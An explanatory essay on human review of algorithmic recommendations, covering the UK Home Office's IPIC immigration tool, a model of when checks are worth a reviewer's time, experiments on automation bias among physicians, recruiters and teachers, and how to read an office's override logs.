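Caseworkers at the UK Home Office have to do more work to reject a recommendation than to accept it. The department's Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases tool (IPIC), first piloted in 2016, applies fixed rules to immigration records and recommends people for an enforcement step. The steps include preparing someone's removal from the UK, moving them to digital reporting, and passing their details to another public body. The charity Privacy International obtained redacted training manuals through freedom of information requests, and its *Submissions to the Information Commissioner's Office* (2025) describes the process.

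The caseworker opens a recommended case and sees tabs on matters such as identity, travel documents, family, vulnerability and barriers to removal. They then accept the recommendation, reject it or put it on hold. They can accept without giving an explanation, but to reject they must choose a reason from a menu and can add a written explanation. In removal cases, they must also update other Home Office systems so that IPIC does not recommend the person again. Under several sets of rules, caseworkers have 5 days to reverse an acceptance and 20 days to reverse a rejection.

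Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance. The extra work supports that description, but asking for a reason also has a sensible purpose. According to the manuals, the reasons help staff find faults in the rules and the data. The two time limits are harder to interpret. Caseworkers have longer to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse, but this may be because the Home Office wants to act quickly on accepted cases.

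The instructions for review also vary. The manuals for removals tell caseworkers to consult the main case databases before deciding. The manual for failed EU Settlement Scheme applicants gives this instruction only for changing a decision later, not for making the first one. Caseworkers could read the whole file in either case, but only the removals manuals tell them to look beyond the IPIC screen from the start.

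Training manuals can't show how long caseworkers spend on a file. The best evidence about practice comes from lawyers. Jeremy Bloom of the law firm Duncan Lewis, in a statement released by Privacy International (2025), said that officials sometimes accept IPIC recommendations without giving reasons. This is a problem for a client who wants to challenge a decision, but it is weaker evidence of careless review, because the tool doesn't prompt officials for reasons when they accept.

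An earlier dispute over the release of these documents went to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection and freedom of information. According to the ICO's *Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that it encourages staff to reject inappropriate recommendations and sets no targets for how many they accept or reject. It also said that accepting a recommendation doesn't start the enforcement action, because staff must still enter the action in the main casework system.

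The last point matters because an acceptance rate would overstate how often caseworkers follow the tool if they sometimes accept a recommendation and then decide against the action. The absence of acceptance targets is also relevant, but it doesn't rule out pressure to work fast. Privacy International argues in *Automating the hostile environment* that casework targets and backlogs could lead officials to approve recommendations without much thought. Even without an acceptance target, an official with a long queue could prefer to accept a recommendation because it is quicker.

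The ICO accepted the Home Office's description of IPIC and allowed the department to keep parts of the documents secret. But that was a freedom of information decision, so it did not settle whether the human review satisfies data protection law. Privacy International also points out that the Home Office told the ICO that IPIC involves no profiling, although the department's own data protection assessment accepted that it does.

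On 18 August 2025, Privacy International filed a data protection complaint asking the ICO to stop the Home Office from processing data with the tool. The charity argues that review is so limited in some cases that the decisions may count as solely automated. Despite its headline, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reports only that the charity had filed the complaint, not that the ICO had opened an investigation. As of August 2026, Privacy International's own account, *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*, recorded no decision.

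The complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office used to review whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The tool recommended either keeping the tag or replacing it with a handheld tracker, and reviewers could accept or reject that recommendation. But a separate harm score set the minimum time a person had to wear the tag, and staff seem only to have entered data for that score and checked whether the time had passed. A low rejection rate for this tool would not cover the harm score, because caseworkers had no button for rejecting it. The Home Office says it stopped using the tool in August 2023, although Privacy International cites a letter from May 2024 that refers to an automated recommendation.

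### When a check is worth the reviewer's time

Economists would treat the time, effort and blame in these cases as costs that a reviewer weighs against the benefit of finding an error. A reviewer gains by checking a file when:

(chance of tool error) × (chance of spotting it) × (benefit to the reviewer of catching it) > cost of the check

Suppose a proper check of a benefit claim takes 20 minutes and finds 80% of errors. Reviewers value the credit and satisfaction of catching a mistake as much as 300 minutes of their own time. If the software is wrong in 10% of cases, a check is worth 0.10 × 0.80 × 300 = 24 minutes to the reviewer, which is more than the time it takes. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, the same check is worth only 4.8 minutes, and the reviewer does better by confirming the recommendation without checking the claim. The break-even error rate is about 8.3%.

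For the office's 40,000 claims, this produces an odd result, assuming that checks never introduce new errors:

| Software's error rate | Value of a check to the reviewer | Reviewer checks? | Catch rate | Wrong decisions per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 minutes | Yes | 80% | 800 |
| 8% | 19.2 minutes | No | 0% | 3,200 |
| 2% | 4.8 minutes | No | 0% | 800 |

If the software's error rate falls from 10% to 8%, the office makes four times as many wrong decisions because the reviewers stop checking. Even at 2%, the office makes as many wrong decisions as it did with the worst software in the table. But it saves more than 13,000 hours of checking a year, which may be a good reason to buy the better software.

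Real reviewers wouldn't all stop checking at 8.3%. Some care more than others, and some files take longer to check, so the catch rate would fall gradually as the software improved. Reviewers also have to guess the error rate. Those who rarely check will find few errors and may conclude that the software is better than it is.

At the benefits office, reviewers catch at most 20% of errors rather than the 80% in the table. If they valued catching an error at 150 minutes instead of 300, a check would be worth only 12 minutes to them, and they would skip most files.

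Lack of time could produce the same rate even if reviewers were perfectly motivated. Two full-time employees who each work 1,650 hours a year can do at most 9,900 checks of 20 minutes, even if confirming the remaining claims takes no time. They would come across about 990 errors and correct 792 of them, close to the 800 overrides in the log. Checking all 40,000 claims would require eight reviewers.

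The work and risk of overriding also reduce the benefit of catching an error. If a catch is worth 300 minutes to a reviewer, but overriding means 30 minutes of forms and expected trouble that the reviewer would spend 280 minutes to avoid, the net benefit is minus 10 minutes. The reviewer wouldn't override the error even if somebody else pointed it out. This fits the Polish clerks who confirmed profiles they knew were wrong. Quicker checks would not have helped in those cases.

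The formula includes only the reviewer's own benefit, but the claimant may have much more to lose. Suppose a corrected error is worth 2,000 minutes of staff time once we include the claimant's interests. At an error rate of 2%, a check is then worth 32 minutes, so the office should want it even though the reviewer has no reason to do it. If the correction were worth only 400 minutes, the check would be worth 6.4 minutes, and skipping it would be the right decision for everyone. Skipping checks may therefore be right for the office as well as the reviewer, but someone has to estimate how much harm the errors do.

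### A better tool and less careful recruiters

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people put in less effort when they have a better tool. He hired 181 professional recruiters to judge job applicants' mathematical ability from their résumés. Each recruiter assessed 44 applications, for a total of nearly 8,000 assessments. Dell'Acqua could check their judgments because the applicants' data came from an international survey that had tested adults' skills.

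He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI, with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, or with one that was right about 85% of the time. The recruiters with the better AI assessed applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the AI's recommendation automatically. Those with the worse AI put in more effort and got better at working with it during the task. Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the difference.

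The random assignment makes this good evidence that the quality of the AI changed how carefully the recruiters worked. The reason is less clear. They may have reasonably decided that checking a good AI wasn't worth the effort, as in the formula, or they may have trusted it too readily, and either would shorten the time they spent on a résumé. Estimating someone's maths ability from a résumé is also unusual work, and a recruiter who assesses 44 applications for a study has less at stake than one who will have to work with the person hired. The effect could be much larger or smaller in a benefits office, where a reviewer can check a claim against written rules.

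### Deferring to the better judge

Reviewers may also follow a tool because they have good reason to think it is better than they are. Suppose the benefits reviewers would be wrong on 15% of claims when deciding alone, the software would be wrong on 10%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 22% of claims, made up of 13.5% where only the software is right and 8.5% where only the reviewer is right. The software would therefore be right in about 61% of disagreements.

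These reviewers would get 15% of decisions wrong if they always followed their own view, and 10% wrong if they always followed the software, in which case their disagreement rate would be zero. Portela and colleagues found a similar benefit in their experiment on reoffending.

Reviewers can do better still if they can tell when their own judgment is reliable. A payslip that contradicts the software's calculation is a much stronger reason to override than a vague impression that a claim looks wrong. Suppose the reviewers find such clear evidence in 2% of claims, override only those, and are right in 95% of them. They make 800 overrides, correct 760 errors and introduce 40, which lowers the error rate from 10% to 8.2%. The office's 2% disagreement rate could come from this policy. Its reviewers would then be doing about as well as anyone can with 800 overrides, though they would still miss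 81% of the software's errors.

This defence works only if reviewers know how good the software is and how good they are themselves. If they are better judges than the software, deferring to it makes decisions worse. Before the audit, the benefits reviewers had no figure for the software's accuracy, so their deference could have been sensible only by luck. Reviewers in that position may have heard a lot about the software from the people who bought it, but such accounts are poor evidence of its accuracy.

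If a tool is better than its reviewers in most cases, an organisation might reasonably let the tool make the decision. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Susan Athey, Kevin Bryan and Joshua Gans (2020) model an organisation that gives the final say either to an AI or to an employee. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims more closely, whereas the employee has preferences of their own. But the employee can, with effort, find out useful things about the options. They have less reason to make that effort if the AI may decide regardless of what they find.

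The organisation therefore has to choose between decisions that fit its aims and an employee who is motivated to investigate. In the model, an organisation that needs the employee's effort is more likely to give the employee the final say. It may also spend less on making the AI reliable, or even adopt a biased AI, because an employee who can't count on the AI's choice has more reason to look into the case. Dell'Acqua's results fit this prediction.

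The model is harder to apply to a benefits office. In the model, authority motivates the employee because they care which option is chosen. A reviewer with no personal stake in a stranger's claim may not work any harder just because they have the final say. The authority also has to be real. The Polish clerks formally had the final say, but they expected trouble if they used it.

Making the tool less reliable would be a bad idea where reviewers are short of time rather than motivation. If the benefits office's two reviewers can check only a quarter of the files, raising the software's error rate from 10% to 12% would add 800 wrong recommendations a year. The reviewers would catch about 160 of these, so about 640 more claimants would get the wrong decision.

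## How often people follow wrong recommendations

Reviewers with plenty of time and nothing to fear from an override may still confirm a wrong recommendation because they saw it before they decided. Research on this began in aviation, and many recent experiments involve doctors. Experimenters know which recommendations are wrong, often because they made them wrong on purpose, so they can measure how often people follow the wrong ones, which a benefits office usually can't do.

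These experiments show fairly clearly that wrong advice can lead people into mistakes they would not have made alone. The experiments differ in how often this happened, and in several, people ignored good advice instead.

### How automation bias works

In 1996, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka described automation bias as a mental shortcut. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. People make an *error of commission* when they follow wrong advice, and an *error of omission* when they fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

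Suppose the benefits software misreads a payslip and recommends refusing a claim. A reviewer who refuses it even though the file shows the correct wage has made an error of commission. If the software also warns about missing documents but overlooks one, a reviewer who fails to notice because no warning appeared has made an error of omission. Errors of omission are harder to find in an override log because, without an alert, the reviewer had nothing to accept or reject.

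*Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues, who thought that automated cues make people less likely to look for other evidence, or to use all the evidence they already have. Requiring reviewers to open every document addresses only the first problem.

*Complacency*, a related idea, means checking a system too little because it has usually worked. Checking less is complacent only if the system's error rate and the possible harm justify more checking. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued in a 2010 review that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. People with several tasks tend to neglect the one that the system seems to be handling well.

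Even people who check a recommendation may be subject to *anchoring*, in which the first number they see pulls their own estimate towards it. A reviewer who would have rated someone's risk 4 out of 10 may see the tool's rating of 8, disagree, and settle on 6. A yes/no recommendation doesn't allow this kind of compromise, but it can still influence which evidence the reviewer looks for.

### Doctors and a failing AI

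In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an AI tool that people have reason to trust stops working. In a laboratory, they asked 48 physicians, a count that includes 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation tests.

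The researchers had edited the recommendations so that the AI was right on 9 of the first 10 recordings, 6 of the next 10, 5 of the next 10 and none of the last 10. For the last 10, they also paired each sound with the image of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so physicians were right only when they overrode it. They therefore caught 58% of the wrong recommendations and followed the other 42%.

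Participants would have made some of those mistakes without the AI. But half of them classified each sound before they saw the recommendation, which gave a measure of their unaided accuracy. Unaided accuracy did not decline significantly over the four blocks. From the second block on, accuracy with the AI was lower than unaided accuracy, so the wrong recommendations were making people less accurate.

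The physicians relied too much on the AI once it was bad, but they had relied on it too little in the first block, when it was good. In that block the AI was right 90% of the time and the physicians only 81%, so they must have replaced correct recommendations with wrong answers in at least 8.5% of cases.

Only 6 of the 48 physicians reported afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when asked directly about changes in the system. Their average trust fell slightly, from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Those who answered first also became less confident in their unaided answers, even though those answers were as accurate as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the physicians questioned their own judgement rather than the AI. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) also found that physicians struggle to learn from evidence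 that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the results. The software also failed unusually quickly and completely, but a slower decline would presumably have been even harder to notice. An office therefore shouldn't treat a lack of complaints from its reviewers as evidence that the software still works.

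### Choosing a fair comparison

Other experiments have found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to standard categories, with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

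These figures compare how people did with wrong advice and with right advice. Part of the gap may come from right advice helping people, and part from wrong advice misleading them. Only the second part is harm done by the wrong advice, and measuring it requires knowing how the same people would have done with no advice.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial with the same problem. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six written cases in 2025. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations on three of the six cases. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered recommendations and 76.1% in the group with altered ones. A broader score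 for diagnostic reasoning was 84.9% in the first group and 73.3% in the second.

The averages for the second group include three cases with good advice. If both groups did equally well on those, the difference in correct diagnoses on the three flawed cases was about twice the overall difference, or 29 percentage points. Consulting the model was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants did so. The effect on those who read the wrong advice may therefore have been larger. But every participant could get some AI advice, so the trial didn't measure how much worse the second group did than it would have done without AI.

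*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared the benefit of correct AI feedback with the harm of wrong feedback. Participants interpreted X-ray images, saw the AI's feedback and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong. Students' accuracy fell by 9.6 points when the AI was wrong, twice the average. At these rates, the AI would improve overall accuracy unless it was wrong in more than about 74% of cases.

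A loss of 4.8 points is far smaller than the drops of 37 to 60 points among the radiologists. The tasks differed, and people who have already committed to an answer may be less willing to change it, but the choice of comparison probably explains a good part of the gap. That choice can also easily affect how a result is interpreted. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right in 62.5% of cases when an AI suggested the correct diagnosis and in 40.0% when it didn't. The paper calls this difference characteristic of automation bias, but useful advice would also produce it, as would an AI that made its mistakes on difficult cases.

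### People who ignore good advice

In some experiments, people hardly followed the AI at all. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, reports the largest such experiment with professionals. It studied 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

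The researchers first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to repay. The professionals then saw 12 pairs of these people and chose which of each pair to hire or lend to. Each person was described by gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The professionals' own pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had done in the sums or how much that person had repaid.

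Some professionals decided alone, while others saw grades from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality, or a "generic" AI, which used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the generic AI group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two AIs equally, but they didn't follow either very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two grades above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the problem was *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to use advice from an algorithm, rather than automation bias.

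The generic AI still changed who was chosen. Participants who decided alone favoured women, while those with the generic AI favoured men, even though they went against its advice in close to half of the pairs with a two-grade gap. A small push in the same direction on many decisions was enough to produce a discriminatory result, so a high disagreement rate doesn't show that reviewers have corrected for a tool's bias.

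Experts can also repeat their mistakes when the tool is right. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve, and misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. An AI then gave every severe case a high probability of being severe, but the misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly. Most of the errors were on a less obvious form of the disease, and the cardiologists kept making them despite the AI's correct results.

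*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which physicians who could use a language model scored 76% on written cases, while those without it scored 74%. The model alone, however, scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

*Beyond AI advice* reports how people resolved disagreements with an AI in ten datasets from medicine, misinformation and other fields. They adopted the AI's answer only 34% of the time when it was right, and rejected it 80% of the time when it was wrong.

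Given these rates, the 2% override rate in the benefits office's log is surprisingly low. Reviewers who would be wrong on 15% of claims when working alone, with errors independent of the software's, would initially disagree with it on 22% of claims. If they resolved those disagreements like the people in the ten datasets, they would override about 16% of recommendations. Reviewers who formed their own views and stuck to them would also override far more than 2%, unless their errors largely overlapped with the software's or they found overriding too burdensome. If neither is the case, the most likely explanation is that they seldom form a separate view of the claim.

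People can rely on an AI too much and too little in the same task. In an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the quality of their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident, much as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did when they had a better AI. In the worst case, someone examines the evidence less carefully because of the AI, then trusts their own weaker judgement over the AI's prediction.

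People can also be less likely to correct a wrong answer when an AI agrees with it. The trivia teams in *AI, Take the Wheel* gave an answer, saw suggestions from two AIs and then chose a final answer. They missed 3.9% of their chances to benefit from a correct suggestion and gave up a correct answer for a wrong suggestion in 1.7% of cases. But when one AI agreed with the team's wrong first answer, the rate of missed chances rose to 64.5%. A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the software may similarly become more certain of it.

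### The same grade from a colleague or an AI

People may treat advice differently if they think it comes from a machine. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a grade of 5 out of 10 and a list that marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw an exercise with four correct answers, which deserved an 8, so the 5 was too harsh. Others saw one with a single correct answer, which deserved a 2, so the 5 was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI, then asked the teachers for their own grade.

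When the suggested grade of 5 was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points, or 22% of the 1.38-point average. When the 5 was too lenient, it made no clear difference whether teachers thought it came from a colleague (off by 1.93 points on average) or an AI (1.81 points).

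The teachers deferred slightly more to a grade supposedly given by an AI than to one from a colleague, but only when the grade was too strict. Attributing a grade to an AI did not make them distrust it.

The grade teachers saw influenced them much more than the label saying who had given it. They could work out the right grade by counting the correct answers, and leaving the 5 unchanged would have produced a gap of 3 points. Even when the grade was labelled as a colleague's, the average gap was between 1.4 and 1.9 points. This looks like anchoring on the grade, whoever it came from, though some teachers may have thought that fair grading required more than counting.

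Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI seem competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the effect itself. Teachers rated the AI's ability below the colleague's whether the grade was harsh or lenient, and gave these ratings only after grading the exercise. If the pattern carries over to benefits decisions, a claimant wrongly refused by software could get slightly less benefit of the doubt than one wrongly refused by a colleague.

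### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement. One possible remedy is to make people decide before they see the recommendation. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, a term for procedures that make people think about a case for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that cognitive forcing can reduce overreliance on AI.

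In the heart-sound trial, this remedy did not help. Over all four blocks, the physicians who classified each sound first did about as well as those who saw the recommendation first. In the last block, where the AI was always wrong, those who classified first got 52% correct and the others 65%. That difference has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. A test across all four blocks does indicate that the two groups responded differently as the AI got worse, but it doesn't show that deciding first protected physicians from the AI's errors.

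The conflict may arise partly because deciding first helps only people who then keep their correct answers. In the last block, the AI contradicted every correct first answer. Physicians who believed it was 96% accurate and weren't sure what they had heard had some reason to switch to its answer. Physicians who saw the recommendation first never had the AI contradict an answer they had just given, so they may have lost less confidence.

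The studies also measured different outcomes. The Columbia study measured how much people deferred, while the heart-sound trial measured whether they were right. People who defer less will make fewer mistakes when the AI is wrong but more when it is right, so a remedy can reduce deference without improving accuracy.

Deciding first also takes longer. Schlicker and colleagues think it might still be worthwhile because it could preserve diagnostic skills, but their experiment was too short to test this.

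### Explanations, warnings and a second AI

Explanations have had disappointing results as a way to help reviewers spot bad reasoning. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports on an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues with a deliberately biased AI. Clinicians were right 61.7% of the time when they saw only its predictions and 63.9% when they also saw explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the expert dermatologists in one of the *Beyond AI advice* datasets, advice with explanations was no more helpful than advice alone.

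Explanations can increase deference. In the Columbia study, physicians deferred particularly strongly when they saw a language model's explanation before making their own judgement. A fluent explanation gives people reasons to agree, and it may be just as persuasive when the answer is wrong.

The content of the explanation probably matters. The trivia teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when the AI's explanation cited specific clues from the question. A benefits reviewer can similarly check a statement such as "the March payslip shows £1,900" against the file. An explanation that only lists income as an important factor is much harder to use. But the trivia teams also tended to trust explanations because of superficial features, such as quotations, that did not predict whether the AI was right.

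General warnings about accuracy have also worked poorly. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) compared five ways of telling people how well an AI performs, in an experiment with 272 participants. Stating the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions, but showing how it had performed on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong.

An overall accuracy figure is the same for every case. If benefits software is wrong on 2% of simple claims and 42% of complicated ones, a notice that it is 90% accurate does not help reviewers decide which claims to check. A notice that it was wrong on 42 of the last 100 claims with foreign income would help them. To produce such a notice, the benefits office would need reliable outcomes for enough similar claims, and it would need to choose the right definition of "similar".

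Stating an AI's accuracy can also do harm if the figure is out of date. Schlicker and colleagues think the 96% figure may have led their physicians to overestimate the failing AI. The Pakistani trial shows that people trained in AI use may still follow wrong recommendations. But all of its physicians had completed the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained ones would have done worse.

Another possibility is to show people advice from more than one AI. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 348 people to predict someone's income, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether one person would want to meet another again after a speed date. Participants made a prediction, saw advice from one, three or five AIs that were each right 70% of the time, and then made a final prediction. Strong agreement among the AIs led people to rely on them too much. A single dissenting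 AI reduced the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people. Small panels improved accuracy compared with one AI, but larger panels didn't improve it further.

For an office, the dissent would have to come from a substantially different system. Two programs trained on the same past decisions are likely to make many of the same mistakes, and their agreement would then make reviewers more confident without good reason.

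### Combining independent judgements

These remedies all rely on people to judge whether advice is good. The tie-break procedure in *Beyond AI advice* avoids this by using two people, neither of whom sees the AI's answer. The second person decides only the cases where the first person and the AI disagree.

The researchers simulated this procedure by combining the AI's answers with unaided judgements that people had already given, using every possible pair of people for each case. They compared the results with the decisions of people who had seen the AI's advice. The ten datasets contained more than 41,000 human judgements. The simulated procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

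Most of the gain came from cases where the first person wrongly disagreed with the AI. In every 100 cases, the first person and the AI disagreed in about 34. The AI was right in about 21 of these and wrong in about 13. People with advice decided correctly in about 7 of the 21 and 10 of the 13, while the second person decided correctly in about 15 of the 21 but only 6 of the 13.

The procedure was more accurate overall than people with advice because the AI was right 77% of the time, but it was about 12 percentage points less accurate on cases where the AI was wrong. An organisation that wants the most correct decisions may prefer the procedure, but one that keeps reviewers mainly to protect people from the tool's errors may not, especially if wrongly refusing a claim does more damage than wrongly granting one.

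How much an office would gain depends on how independent the errors are. If all errors at the benefits office are independent and reviewers working alone are again wrong on 15% of claims, the first reviewer and the software will both be right on 76.5% of claims. A second reviewer settles 85% of their disagreements correctly, which adds correct decisions on another 18.7% of all claims and leaves a final error rate of 4.8%.

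That result is probably too optimistic. If the second reviewer did only as well as the tie-breakers in the ten datasets, the error rate would be 9.9%, about the same as for the software alone. The office would also need reviewers to assess all 40,000 claims without help and 8,800 of them a second time. In the ten datasets, between 22% and 49% of cases needed a tie-break.

### From the laboratory to the office

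Wrong advice is usually much more common in experiments than in a working system. It made up 30% of the later mammogram suggestions, and participants received it in half of the cases in one group of the Pakistani trial and for all of the last 10 heart sounds. Researchers include more errors because a participant who judges 40 cases would probably see none from a tool that is wrong 1% of the time. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes the *prevalence effect*, in which people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Reviewers with a very good tool may therefore catch a smaller share of its errors than laboratory participants do.

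Heavy workloads and time pressure also make people more likely to follow wrong recommendations, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of ordinary clinical work in which computer readings wrongly reported an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted about a quarter of these readings, and in 10% of cases patients received drugs they did not need.

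Other differences can make wrong recommendations easier to catch at work than in an experiment. The physicians in the heart-sound trial had a recording, an image and a few facts about the patient, whereas a doctor in a clinic can examine the patient or order another test, and a benefits reviewer can ask the claimant for a document. Mistakes also have real consequences at work, although fear of blame can make reviewers either more careful or more deferential.

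*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* tested whether doctors copied a chatbot in a real-world trial. The researchers tried to identify chatbot-assisted consultations from the doctors' notes and did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. This is good evidence that the doctors were not copying the chatbot wholesale. It is weaker evidence about whether they would catch its mistakes, because notes written with and without the chatbot would also look alike if the doctors and the chatbot usually reached the same conclusions.

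Finally, the tasks differ. Reviewers can often find the answer to a benefit claim in the file, while a faint heart murmur can remain uncertain after several replays. A manager who applied the 58% catch rate from the last block of the heart-sound trial would expect reviewers to correct 2,320 of the software's 4,000 errors, but they made only 800 overrides in total. The inexperienced radiologists' rate of 19.8% would give 792 corrections, which is close to the logged number only by coincidence.

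## Reading the decision log

A manager can't learn from experiments how carefully their own reviewers work, but the office may already have records of thousands of those reviewers' decisions. The pattern of overrides is often more informative than the overall override rate. The benefits office, for example, could easily find out which 800 recommendations its reviewers changed, who changed them and how long each decision took. Each pattern has several possible causes, some of them innocent, so the log is most useful for deciding where to look more closely.

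### What to record

An office that wants to study its reviewers' decisions needs more than the recommendation and the outcome:

| Field | What to store |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Every version, with the data and the software release behind it |
| Score | The number, the cut-off at the time, and whether the reviewer could see them |
| Final decision | The outcome, including partial awards and requests for documents |
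| Reviewer | Who decided, and who had to approve an override |
| Times | When the reviewer opened the file, saw the recommendation and decided |
| Evidence opened | Which documents, and whether before or after the recommendation appeared |
| Reason | A short reason for every override and for a random sample of confirmations |
| Later correction | Who changed the decision and why, and whether an appeal, audit or complaint led to it |

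If the system asks for reasons only when a reviewer disagrees, as IPIC does, the benefits office will have explanations for 800 decisions and none for the other 39,200. Asking for reasons on some confirmations also makes the effort of confirming closer to the effort of disagreeing.

The log should show whether a person changed the decision or only the document. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) proposes a standard for recording how people intervene in the work of AI agents. The standard includes a marker that shows whether the person kept the agent's decision and expressed it better, or replaced it with another decision. For example, a benefits reviewer who rewrites a confusing refusal letter has improved the letter without changing the refusal.

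*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends auditing decision records for missing fields. Gaps can have harmless explanations. If a reviewer's log never shows an opened document, the reviewer may be skipping the evidence or reading it on paper.

### Where the overrides fall

Suppose the benefits software scores each claim from 0 to 100 and recommends granting those that score 50 or more. About 4,000 claims a year score between 45 and 55, and the software is wrong on 40% of them, or 1,600. It makes its other 2,400 errors on the remaining 36,000 claims, an error rate of under 7%.

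Reviewers who judge claims for themselves should override the software much more often near the cut-off, where it makes more errors. If they instead override 2% of claims at every score, they change only 80 borderline decisions and catch at most 5% of the errors near the cut-off.

A flat pattern of overrides across scores can have an innocent cause. If most of the software's errors come from misread payslips, they may occur at any score, even near 0 or 100. Reviewers who have to justify each override may also save them for obvious mistakes, which rarely have scores near the cut-off. A cluster of overrides near the cut-off, meanwhile, doesn't prove that anyone read the files, because a reviewer who sees a score of 51 can guess that it's safe to disagree.

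Comparing the direction of overrides with that of the software's errors can show whether reviewers catch one kind of error more often than the other. Suppose the audit finds that 3,000 of the software's 4,000 errors are wrong refusals and 1,000 are wrong grants, while reviewers changed 760 refusals to grants and 40 grants to refusals. The reviewers caught at most about 25% of the wrong refusals and 4% of the wrong grants. They may be avoiding refusals because refused claimants complain. But wrong grants may also be harder to spot, such as when a claimant hasn't declared some income and nothing in the file mentions it.

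Override rates can differ widely between risk levels. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) studied 259,571 people under federal probation supervision in the United States. A tool scored each person from 0 to 18 and assigned one of four risk ratings, which officers could change with a supervisor's approval. Officers changed 10.6% of the ratings, nearly always to a higher one. By the paper's counts, they changed about 15% of the low ratings but only 33 of some 22,000 high ratings.

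Officers moved the person all the way to high in 47% of their overrides of low ratings. Much of this came from a policy that let officers raise the level of anyone convicted of a sex offence, which accounted for 45% of all overrides. When officers overrode low ratings at their own discretion, they moved three-quarters of people up by just one level, which is consistent with mainly correcting borderline scores. An analyst who mixed the two kinds of override would misunderstand how officers judge individual cases.

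Officers most often justified a discretionary override by citing a drug or alcohol problem, which the tool already scores. Some officers may have known that a person's problem was worse than their score reflected, while others may have counted the same problem twice.

Breaking decisions down by case type can show whether people approve everything or only certain types of case. Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, asks users for permission before it runs certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans the assistant presents for approval.

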